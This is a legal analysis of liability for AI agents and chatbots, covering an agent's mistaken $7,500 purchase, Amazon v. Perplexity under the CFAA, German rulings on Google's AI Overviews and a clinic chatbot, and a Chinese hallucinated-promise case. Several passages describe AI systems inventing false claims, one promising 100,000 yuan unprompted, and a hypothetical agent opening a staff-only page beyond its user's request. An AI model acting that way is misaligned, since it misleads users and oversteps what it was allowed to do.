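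The statement does bear on whose knowledge counts in a claim for deceit, which requires a person who knew that what was said was false or did not care whether it was true. A&O Shearman reports that, in the Taskforce's view, this person need not have reviewed the particular output, but people must have been sufficiently involved in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment. For a system that learns, a court could therefore look beyond the code and examine the decision to deploy it, including what those who made that decision already knew about the system's faults.

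The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy for a different purpose, to define an AI system. Such a system is machine-based, is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but does not have to. The act's introductory text describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. It also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so Boonen's program would probably fall outside the act.

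Under the AI Act, autonomy mainly means working without human involvement, while the Taskforce's marks concern what people can predict, explain and control. Boonen's software traded all night without supervision, but its response to an empty order book was fixed in advance. An agent that asks for approval before every purchase may be well supervised and still choose products in ways that nobody can predict. The AI Act's definition determines which products the Act regulates, not to whom a purchase is attributed.

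### A charger for $7,500

Suppose an office manager tells a language-model agent to reorder laptop chargers whenever stock runs low, and sets no price limit. One night a shop's pricing program loses its data and falls back on a price of $7,500 for a charger that normally costs $30. The agent buys one, in a situation its developer never considered.

Under UETA, a court would ask whether the office was using the agent to make purchases. It was, so there is a contract. The office's account settings and the order record would probably be enough to prove this, and E-SIGN would not prevent it. UETA also lets an individual undo some errors made when dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 11 instead of 1, but here no individual made the error, so the office would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The American Law Institute's summary of contract law is fairly generous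 to mistaken parties. It lets them out of a contract if they do not bear the risk of the mistake, the mistake is serious enough, and the other side had reason to know of it.

The reasoning in Bockhorst's case would also make it hard for the office to blame the machine, because the office chose the agent and left out a price limit, much as State Farm's employee left out the accident. When someone at the office saw the order confirmation would matter too. If the manager noticed the price and did nothing for a month, the shop could argue that the office had accepted the price.

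Under the Singapore majority's test, the court would look at what the shop's programmer knew and intended, because the shop gains from the mistake. What the agent's developer had in mind would hardly matter. The shop's code should contain the $7,500 price, and its records may show who entered it and when. The programmer may have chosen an absurd price so that nobody would buy while the data was missing. In that case she had good reason to think that only a mistaken customer would accept it, but she was not trying to profit. The office would probably lose. It would also struggle to show that its mistake concerned a term, since the agent accepted the price on the page.

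Now suppose the shop also uses a language model to set its prices, and the model came up with $7,500 by itself. No line of code sets that price, and no programmer chose it. If a court read the test literally, the shop would be safe because its developer never thought about the case. The majority would not have welcomed this result, since it did not want the test to shield every trader who uses an algorithm. The court's best remaining option is the part of the test that covers whoever was running the system. If the shop had received complaints about absurd prices the week before and left the model on, the court would have some human knowledge to examine.

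Mance's test would give the same answer whichever kind of software the shop used. Any reasonable shopkeeper would see that nobody means to pay $7,500 for an ordinary charger, and evidence of normal prices would prove it. UNCITRAL's rule would probably also protect the office, but the office would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the purchase. That would be harder if the agent had overpaid before.

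Evidence about the agent itself is most useful if the office sues the developer. The logs may record which page the agent read and any reasoning the model wrote before buying, though this text is not a reliable account of what produced the decision. An expert could also show the agent the same page 1,000 times. If it bought the charger 300 times, modest testing would have revealed the problem, but if it did so once, the developer has a much better case that the purchase was unforeseeable. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce expects experts to use such simulations to compare different inputs or safeguards. It also reports that courts may draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records left the cause uncertain.

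Such experiments measure how often an agent does something, not whether anyone intended it, and they require the developer to have kept the version of the model that made the purchase. According to the Law Gazette, the Taskforce itself warned of "liability gaps" where claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

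## Who acts when a user's agent uses a website

When an AI agent shops on a website, the visitor could be the customer who sent it or the company that built it. The Ninth Circuit decided which it was for one product on August 4, 2026, in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

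The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information from it. A company that sues under the act must also show a loss of at least $5,000. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its assistant out of the store, and the trial judge treated the case as a question of permission. The appeal judges concluded that the users had accessed Amazon's servers, so Amazon's refusal of permission to Perplexity no longer mattered under the act.

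### Amazon's warnings and the lawsuit

About a year before the lawsuit, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using AI agents on Amazon's site. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released the Comet browser, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Perplexity also declined to give Comet's assistant a distinctive "user-agent string", the line of text that tells a website which software is visiting. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that such a string would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon found another way to identify Comet and blocked it. Perplexity then released an update that got around the block, according to *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

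In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) set out its complaints and demanded that Perplexity stop. It complained, for example, that shoppers who used Comet could not add products to a delivery already on its way to them. It also objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. SiliconANGLE suggested that Amazon had another motive, because it earns a lot from advertising and an AI agent doesn't look at adverts.

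Perplexity called the letter bullying, and Amazon sued within days. Amazon's complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), described a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred the assistant from Amazon's site. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon was likely to win, because Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the users'. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on March 17, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

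The appeal judges heard argument in June and ruled for Perplexity in August. Amazon asked them to rehear the case, arguing that they should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). This objection is only partly persuasive. Which computers exchanged data is a question of fact, but whether that exchange counts as "access" by Perplexity depends on what the statute means, which appeal judges decide for themselves. On September 10, the court refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

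The lawsuit has since continued before the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. No court has ruled on this allegation.

### Why the judges treated the user as the visitor

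When Comet shops on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and follows the instructions they return. The user's browser makes every request to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers and Amazon's never contact each other.

The court's reasoning from these facts has five steps:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person.
2. To access a computer means to gain entry to it.
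3. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers.
4. The assistant is a tool that carries out the user's request and cannot act wholly independently.
5. So the user enters Amazon's servers with the assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

The judges' reading of "whoever" rules out the assistant as the one who entered Amazon's servers, "however advanced" it is, but it does not rule out Perplexity, because the definition they cited includes companies. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. A company can enter a building through its staff or its machines, so the judges needed a further reason to say that Perplexity had not entered the servers.

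The Ninth Circuit based its answer on the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court had described in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The Ninth Circuit first found that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. It then found that the user, not Perplexity, was using the assistant as a tool to get in. In the court's view, receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not "by themselves" mean that Perplexity had gained entry.

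The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA allows both criminal penalties and civil claims, and its words have the same meaning in both, so the rule helped Perplexity even though nobody had charged it with a crime. The judges also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, prosecutors might accuse a customer of helping it by asking for a charger. They thought this was far from the act's purpose of stopping hacking.

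Eric Goldman, the law professor who hosts the blog on which McCarthy wrote, asks in his comments there whether Amazon could now sue users, since the ruling treats them as the ones who accessed the site. For ordinary customers the risk under the CFAA looks small. Amazon lets them into their accounts, and *Van Buren* held that someone who is allowed to use information does not break the act by using it for an improper purpose. A customer whose account Amazon had closed would be in a weaker position, because she would have no permission of her own.

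Amazon lost its claim under California's computer-crime statute for the same reason. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that "access" is broader under that statute but said the question was still who was "accessing or causing the access". This is one of the weaker parts of the ruling, because Perplexity's servers choose the next link and send the instruction to open it. That sounds a lot like causing access, even if it isn't entry.

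### The objection that Perplexity's servers direct each step

Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they steered the assistant through password-protected parts of the store. Perplexity replied that the assistant was like browser features that fill in a user's address or card number, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). This comparison understates what the assistant does, because autofill copies saved details into a form on the user's screen, whereas the assistant decides which page to open next.

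When Comet shops on Amazon, the user is like a customer walking through a shop while a friend on the phone, Perplexity, chooses every aisle without entering. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung tried a different comparison, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity goes in, as Stockopedia reports. The phone call fits the technical facts better because the login cookie stays in the user's browser. But a customer could refuse the friend's directions, whereas the browser carries out whatever instruction arrives, and Staufer and colleagues found that Comet gives users no way to step in during a task. So when the judges said that the user accessed Amazon, they were deciding whose entry it was in law, and did not find that she chose the pages.

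The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had supported Perplexity, called the result right both legally and technically, because users operate the tool. The technical point cannot settle the matter alone. Some malicious programs steal from bank accounts by making the victim's browser send requests to the bank on instructions from the thief's server. The thief's server never contacts the bank, yet no court would say that the victim committed the theft. Comet's case is different because the user asked for the task. Perplexity therefore needed both facts, that its servers did not contact Amazon's and that the assistant was doing what a user had told it to do.

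The second fact is less clear than the first. The judges wrote that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), and explained that it depends on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. That shows the assistant is a tool, but both the user and the company direct it. The judges relied on who had started the task and whose browser had made the requests. They did not weigh how much the user and the company each controlled, or ask, as a Munich court did in a case about false statements, who controlled the algorithm.

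The CFAA also requires intent. Perplexity argued that building a browser and automatically answering its users' prompts did not amount to intentionally accessing Amazon's servers, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026). The judges did not have to decide this because they found that Perplexity had not accessed the servers at all. Intent would matter a great deal if Amazon later proved that Perplexity had accessed them.

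### Power Ventures and BrandTotal

In *Power Ventures*, the precedent behind Chesney's injunction, a company with users' consent kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have voluntarily shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Amazon's case looked very similar, because Perplexity had its users' consent and had received a letter telling it to stop.

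The appeal judges gave two reasons for treating Perplexity differently. First, the court in *Power Ventures* had mostly considered authorisation and had only assumed access. Second, the facts differed because, as Cooley points out, Power Ventures' own systems had sent messages through Facebook. McCarthy notes that the panel did not overturn the older ruling, though some critics had hoped it would. The Perplexity ruling therefore helps only developers that do not enter a website themselves, and those that do still cannot rely on their users' permission after the owner has told them to stay out.

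The trial court's decision in *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022) was closer to Perplexity's position. BrandTotal offered a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The court found that the extension did not access or communicate with Meta's servers. Ropes & Gray reports that the Ninth Circuit accepted that Comet's assistant was more active than this extension, but gave more weight to the fact that neither company's servers communicated directly with the platform.

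The difference in activity deserves more attention than that. BrandTotal's extension read pages that the user had already loaded, so it created no extra work for Meta's servers. The assistant's instructions make the browser request new pages, and Amazon's servers have to answer each request. The panel admitted that the cases on older technology were not a perfect match.

### What the judges did not decide

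The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They limited the ruling to what "access" means in the CFAA and to how this assistant used Amazon's site, on the evidence before them. According to ZwillGen, they declined to say whether a developer with a different degree of control over its agent could be accessing a website itself. They did not rule on whether Perplexity had permission or whether Amazon had lost $5,000.

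They also left open the dispute over how the assistant identified itself. *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a post on the law blog internetcases, argues that this could have changed the result. If Perplexity altered the assistant's user-agent string to get past Amazon's block, it designed part of its product to defeat a specific restriction. That would be good evidence that Perplexity knew it was unwelcome, and it might help to show intent. It is less clear that it would show that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's site, because the user's browser sends the request regardless of the user-agent string.

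The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. In an earlier case, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data did not count as access without authorisation under the CFAA. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

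Amazon is already relying on contract against another product, Meta's AI assistant Muse, which it blocked in September 2026. Constantin reports that shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent broke conditions that Amazon's customers had accepted. The message refers to the customers' agreement, so the customer is the most obvious party in breach. To sue Meta or Perplexity, Amazon would need to prove something more, such as that the company had agreed to the terms itself or had wrongly caused its users to break them.

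Goldman also recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. He calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, the brokers ran the software and RMG relayed their purchase requests through internet addresses associated with RMG. He wonders whether, under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster should have recovered only from the brokers, or whether its win suggests that Amazon ought to beat Perplexity on other theories. RMG seems to have been closer to the websites than Perplexity was, because it relayed the requests rather than only advising on them.

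### Who makes a copy

Copyright law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because computers make copies automatically and courts have to decide who made them. The leading case is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), often called *Cablevision* after the cable company. Cablevision let customers record programmes without having a recorder at home. A customer chose a programme with a remote control, and Cablevision's equipment recorded it and stored the copy on Cablevision's servers. Film and television companies sued Cablevision for making the copies.

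The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the customer had made the copies. It looked for volitional conduct, meaning a deliberate act closely enough connected to the copy, and found it in the customer's choice to record. A customer who asks a copy-shop employee for a photocopy relies on a person who decides to operate the machine, whereas Cablevision's system automatically carried out the customer's command. Cablevision chose which channels to offer, but the court did not think this made the company the one copying each programme.

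Goldman compares the two cases because in both the court had to decide who performed the legally significant act, and both courts chose the user, though for different reasons. In *Cablevision*, the Second Circuit found that the user made the copies even though they were stored on the company's servers. The Ninth Circuit gave great weight to the fact that Perplexity's servers had not accessed Amazon's. Under the Second Circuit's approach, the location of the servers would have mattered less, and the Ninth Circuit would have had to look more closely at what the user had chosen.

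A closer look at who was acting would not necessarily have helped Perplexity. Cablevision's customer got the programme they picked, whereas Comet's user asks for a charger, and software on Perplexity's servers works out which pages to open and which charger fits. No employee makes these choices, so the copy-shop comparison does not quite apply, but the system does more than obey a command. internetcases nevertheless argues that the connection to the user is strong, because she gives the agent a particular goal and it chooses only the means.

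*American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) complicates the matter. Aereo streamed television over the internet from equipment that started working only when a subscriber chose a programme, but the Supreme Court held that Aereo itself performed the programmes. According to internetcases, the difference is that Aereo built its whole system to produce the result that broke the law, while Comet can visit any website. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the cases, though it makes the outcome depend on how a court describes the product. Comet is a general browser, but its assistant is also a product for buying things on other companies' websites without a person looking at those sites.

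### Changing one fact at a time

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning fits a user who sends an agent from her own computer to a shop she has named. Many agents already work differently, and each difference makes a particular part of that reasoning harder to apply.

The finding that only the user's computer contacted Amazon protected Perplexity. That finding would not hold if the browser ran on the developer's server, as it does with ChatGPT Agent. The case would then look much more like *Power Ventures*, in which a letter from the platform was enough to make further access unlawful. Cooley also sees more risk for agents that do not go through the user's computer. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their tools visit.

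The developer could still argue that it only lends the user a computer. When someone shops on Amazon from a library computer, the library's machine contacts the site, but nobody would say that the library had accessed it. The developer could also cite *Cablevision*, in which the customer was responsible for what the company's machines did. But a library doesn't tell its visitors which links to click. With a hosted agent, the developer's machine contacts the site and the developer's model chooses the pages, so the user supplies little more than the original request. On the Ninth Circuit's current reading, the developer would probably be the one accessing the site, which is a strange result because the user typed the same request and received the same charger.

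Amazon's new allegation against Perplexity could raise the same problem even if the product stays the same. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers had communicated with Amazon's servers, the trial judge would no longer have to accept the description the Ninth Circuit relied on.

A scheduled task runs some time after the user gives the instruction. If an office manager sets Comet to check the price of chargers every Monday at 3 a.m. and leaves her laptop on, her browser still sends the requests, so the argument about entry holds. *Cablevision* also supports treating the visit as hers, because its customers could choose a programme before it was broadcast, and the court still treated the copy as theirs.

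The premise that the assistant is carrying out a user's request weakens over the months. If Amazon posted a notice banning AI agents in March, only the agent would load the page, so it would be hard to say that the manager knowingly ignored the notice. The developer may know of the ban because Amazon sent it a letter, but the developer's servers are not the ones contacting Amazon. Many scheduled tasks, however, do run on the developer's servers so that they work when the laptop is closed, and for those tasks the finding about the browser does not hold either.

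An agent may also choose which website to visit. Comet's users told the assistant to shop on Amazon, but a user may ask only for a charger under $30 and let the agent choose the shop. If the agent opens Amazon in her browser, she is still the one accessing the site under the Ninth Circuit's view. But the CFAA covers only intentional access, and she never decided to visit Amazon. A court could reasonably say that she intended to visit whatever shop the agent found, just as a passenger who asks a taxi driver to find a cheap hotel intends to go to the one he picks. That reasoning is harder to accept if the shop had blocked her account or posted a ban that she had not read.

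The developer has a larger role when its model picks the shop. If the developer also earned a commission for sending shoppers to particular sites, Amazon could argue that the developer was using the user's browser for its own purposes. The Ninth Circuit left room for this argument when it declined to rule on developers with more control. But Amazon would still have to prove that someone at the developer intended the visit, and a model's automatic choice is poor evidence of that.

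Treating an agent as its user's tool assumes that it is carrying out the user's direction, and that assumption fails when the agent goes beyond the request. Suppose the manager asks the agent only to compare prices, and it opens a staff-only page on Amazon's site, perhaps because a link was badly protected. *Van Buren* treats entering a forbidden part of a system separately from entering the system itself, so her permission to use the shop doesn't cover the staff page. Her browser opened the page, but she did not ask for it, and without her request the technical facts look like those of the banking malware.

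That does not automatically make the developer responsible under the CFAA. A thief who writes banking malware wants to get into the account, whereas the agent's developer probably never thought about the staff page. If neither the user nor the developer meant to open that page, nobody has intentionally accessed it, and Amazon would have no claim under the act against either. Amazon would do better to sue the developer for negligence, arguing that reasonable safeguards would have kept the agent to its task.

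## Who answers for what an AI system says or promises

When an AI system publishes a falsehood, courts have mostly asked who designed the system and who could have changed what it produced. When Comet shopped on Amazon, the Ninth Circuit looked at whose computer had contacted the store. That test is little help with falsehoods, because nobody doubts which company's servers produced the text.

### Google's AI Overviews

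Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google shows above its ordinary search results. On January 20, 2026, a search for the German word for "scam" and Verlagshaus24, a Munich publishing house's online shop, produced an overview that opened with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious practices and accused it of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, chasing them for money they had already paid and often changing its name. A second search six days later produced an overview that also accused the shop of sending unexpected bills for business listings or "premium packages", supposedly after telephone calls that many customers could not remember. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different company and did not mention the publishers.

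The publishing house and its subsidiary complained to Google by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. On February 10 a search still returned much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The publishers had meanwhile gone to the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026). On May 28 the court granted most of the injunction they wanted. Google must not repeat the false claims and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

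German law lets people demand that whoever infringes their rights stop doing so, without having to prove fault. Google argued that it had at most contributed indirectly, like any search engine that links to other people's pages. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had ruled that a search engine has to act only after somebody alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly responsible instead, because they regarded the overviews as its own content. They gave three reasons:

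1. The overviews presented the search results in new words and a new order. They agreed with the searcher, listed the typical features of the supposed scam and gave advice, a structure that none of the linked pages had.
2. The overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the companies in the law firm's warning. The judges gave this reason the most weight.
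3. Google's approach would have left the publishers with nobody to sue. The owners of the linked sites had not made the false claims, and Google would have owed nothing unless the violation was obvious.

The judges added that Google had to answer for the results because it alone had influence over the AI feature and its algorithms. They inferred this mainly from Google's having introduced the feature, and they did so in interim proceedings, where the parties only have to make their facts credible. Read literally, the finding is too broad, because other people also influence the results. Website authors write the pages the feature uses, and the searcher writes the question, which here was a leading one (although Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam"). But only Google can change how the system turns web pages into an answer, and the false connection arose at that step.

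This kind of control also explains why the 2018 precedent did not help Google. A search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it can rarely tell whether their claims are true. But Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. The Federal Court of Justice had also protected search engines because people cannot use the internet without them, and the Munich judges did not think this was true of overviews.

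*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the patent and trade mark firm Grünecker, questions whether a natural-language summary should automatically count as the provider's own statement, since search engines have long selected and arranged material automatically. This is a good objection to the judges' first reason but does not affect the second, because a search engine that ranks and excerpts pages does not invent a link between two companies.

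Google also argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that under press law, a newspaper is liable for a false claim on its front page if the claim makes sense by itself, even if a reader could have found the truth inside. The overviews also made sense by themselves, and nothing in their text warned readers that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

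The publishers lost part of their case, over the claim that they worked with a debt collector, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The judges did not think this claim was damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it.

The judges also left open whether a provider has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained twice. Grünecker suggests that this question may matter more to search engines than whose content an overview is. If the duty starts with a complaint, Google mainly needs staff to review complaints, but if it starts earlier, Google has to catch false statements before anyone sees them.

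Reuters reported on June 12 that Google would appeal the German ruling (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). The ruling was not yet final when Connor wrote *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026), and no appeal decision has appeared since.

### Google's statement, but nobody's conviction

The judges classed the main accusation, that the shop was known for dubious practices, as an opinion. The German constitution strongly protects opinions, even unreasonable ones, so the judges had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation. Although they treated the text as Google's own statement, they gave Google's freedom of expression little weight, partly because an algorithm had produced the text and it did not express anyone's conviction.

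This is less contradictory than it sounds. An injunction depends on who caused the harm, not on what they believed, so a company is responsible for its brochure even if no employee believes the claims in it. Freedom of expression, however, protects people's interest in taking a position, and that interest is weaker if nobody took one.

The judges' reasoning is weaker where they define an opinion. They wrote that an opinion is marked by the speaker's personal relationship to its content, then found that no person had such a relationship to this text. By that definition, it is hard to see why the accusation counted as an opinion. The best answer is that German courts interpret a statement as a reasonable reader would understand it, whatever the speaker meant, and a reader would take "dubious" as a judgement. But although the court treated the accusation as an opinion, it gave Google little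 of the protection that opinions normally receive.

None of this changed the result, because the accusation rested on a false connection with other companies, and that alone greatly weakens an opinion's protection. It could matter if an overview drew a harsh conclusion from true facts, such as calling a restaurant overpriced after listing its prices correctly. The restaurant would lose against a newspaper critic who wrote the same sentence but might have a chance against Google.

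### A Berlin court sees it differently

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, described the same technology in almost opposite terms. A perfume company wanted to stop Google's overviews and its "AI Mode" from naming its trade marks when users asked for cheap imitations of its perfumes. EU trade mark law applies only to someone who uses the mark, which requires active conduct and control over the use. The judges found that Google merely provided the technical means for presenting other people's content, without steering what the texts said or giving the impression that they were its own commercial communication.

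The difference is partly factual, because the websites really had compared the imitations with the branded perfumes and the overviews summarised those comparisons. The legal question was also narrower, because a company can be responsible for a text without using the trade marks in it to advertise.

However, the finding that Google did not steer the content is hard to reconcile with the reason for the rule. The judges explained that control matters because it makes sense to order someone to stop only if they are able to. Google could presumably program its system to keep particular brand names out of such answers. The ruling is more convincing where it relies on the impression the texts give, because few users would take a list of imitation perfumes for Google's own advertising.

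### A clinic's chatbot

Aesthetify is a German company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, although neither doctor has a specialist qualification in the field. In reply to two further questions, it attributed specialist titles to the doctors that do not exist.

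The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify for misleading advertising. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave its judgment on May 12, 2026, and the association has published it. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and nobody controlled its individual answers, so those answers did not come from any human decision. It also said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on text from the company's website, which contained no false claims about the two doctors.

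The judges held Aesthetify liable without investigating how autonomous the chatbot was. They assumed that Aesthetify was right on that point and accepted that no human decision lay behind any single answer. But Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot and could set the framework within which it answered. In the judges' view, this gave Aesthetify enough power to steer the chatbot, which was only a technical means of talking to customers.

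Their evidence for this power was that Aesthetify stopped the false claims after the association's warning letter. It switched the chatbot off, then had it reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist" and a filter that removed that word from the answers.

This is good evidence that Aesthetify could control this topic. It is weaker evidence that the company could control the chatbot's output in general, because a single word is easy to block after a complaint. The control was also crude, because Aesthetify had advertised that some of its other doctors really were specialists, and blocking the word would also block true answers about them.

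The Hamm judges relied on a 2021 Federal Court of Justice decision about software that assembled contracts from a customer's answers. That court had treated the contracts as acts of the company behind the software. The Hamm judges admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because people had written the contract software's text blocks. A court could therefore trace each output back to a person, as with the programs in the Singapore cryptocurrency case. The company's control over the framework is the better reason to hold it responsible, because it applies even if nobody wrote the false sentence.

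Aesthetify also argued that it could not have foreseen the chatbot's answers. The judges replied that foreseeability mattered to the duty to prevent other people's violations, and the chatbot was not another person. They added that Aesthetify would have lost on that point too, because anyone considering cosmetic surgery is likely to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and a careful company would have tested that question before launching the chatbot. They left open what would happen if a user had provoked a false answer with a loaded question.

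DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses the Hamm ruling alongside the Canadian decision that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake about refunds. The law firm sees a possible trend towards holding companies effectively strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. It also says the two doctors were held responsible, but the order is against their company. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026.

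In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the auditor Giovanni Vetrugno describes a convergence among German courts, citing the Munich and Hamm rulings along with rulings from Hamburg and Frankfurt. The Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. The Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false overview could make Google liable, but PPC Land reports that the court dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Vetrugno omits the Berlin ruling, which makes the trend less uniform than he suggests.

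### A promise of 100,000 yuan

Courts have been more reluctant to hold companies responsible for an AI system's promises than for its false statements. In June 2025 a man in China asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions, and its answer included a nonexistent campus of a real university. When he objected, the app repeated the claim. It then generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

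The court dismissed the claim. Since the AI model was not a legal person, the promise could bind someone only if it was the developer's. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, and Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* report the facts that prevented this:

- The developer had not authorised the app to make commitments for it, so the app was not acting as its agent, representative or messenger.
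- Nothing showed that the developer had programmed the app to communicate a decision to pay compensation.
- The user could not reasonably rely on the promise, because AI output is uncertain and people generally understand this.

The court based these conclusions on the circumstances of the case. The first two points would look very different for a business that had told its chatbot to offer compensation for late deliveries.

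The user also claimed damages for the false information itself. The court treated the app as a service, not a product, because its output has no stable quality that anyone can inspect. Strict product liability therefore did not apply, and the user had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he himself had suffered harm. The court also thought that strict liability would hinder innovation and that developers have limited control over what their models generate.

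The court divided the developer's duty of care into three parts. The developer must strictly review illegal and harmful content, but it does not have to guarantee that everything else is accurate. It must tell users clearly that the output comes from AI and may be wrong, with extra warnings where safety or property is at stake. It must also use the technical measures that are standard in the industry, with higher requirements in fields such as healthcare and emotional companionship. In this case, the developer had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, completed the required security filings, and produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court found no fault, and it found no harm because the invented campus had not affected any of the user's later decisions.

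The Hangzhou and Hamm rulings conflict less than their results suggest. A clinic can predict that patients will ask about its doctors' qualifications, while the developer of a general-purpose app cannot predict every question about every university. The promise is harder to reconcile, because a developer can foresee that its app might offer users the developer's money, and a filter for such offers should be about as simple as the one Aesthetify installed. The full judgment is not public, and neither summary mentions whether the court considered this.

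Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes that AI providers in China are not bound by hallucinated promises but need clear warnings to avoid the risk that users rely on those promises. That is a fair summary for general-purpose apps, but a company whose website chatbot answers questions about its refunds would find it harder to show that customers should not have believed the chatbot.

### Copied lyrics and a copied superhero

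When an AI system reproduces a protected work, the user who asked for it could plausibly be held responsible. OpenAI argued this in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which the Munich Regional Court decided in November 2025, with different judges from those in the Google case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced when users asked for them. OpenAI replied that the users had produced the output because it would not have existed without their prompts.

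The judges held OpenAI responsible for the song lyrics in its models' answers. Users had entered simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a particular song. OpenAI had chosen the training data, built the models and caused them to memorise the lyrics, so the exact content of the answers came from its models and not from the users. The judges also held that the memorised lyrics inside the models were copies. The ruling was open to appeal.

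In *Cablevision*, US judges had reached the opposite conclusion on a similar argument, treating the customer who pressed "record" as the maker of the copy. ChatGPT's user resembles that customer because she chooses the song, as he chose the programme. But Cablevision only recorded what a channel was broadcasting, while OpenAI had put the lyrics into its models before anyone asked for them.

Because the Munich judges stressed how simple the prompts were, their reasoning may not cover a user who works hard to extract a text, for example by pasting in half a song and asking the model to continue it. The Hamm judges left much the same question open when they declined to rule on answers that users had provoked. In both settings, the case against the company weakens as the user supplies more of the result.

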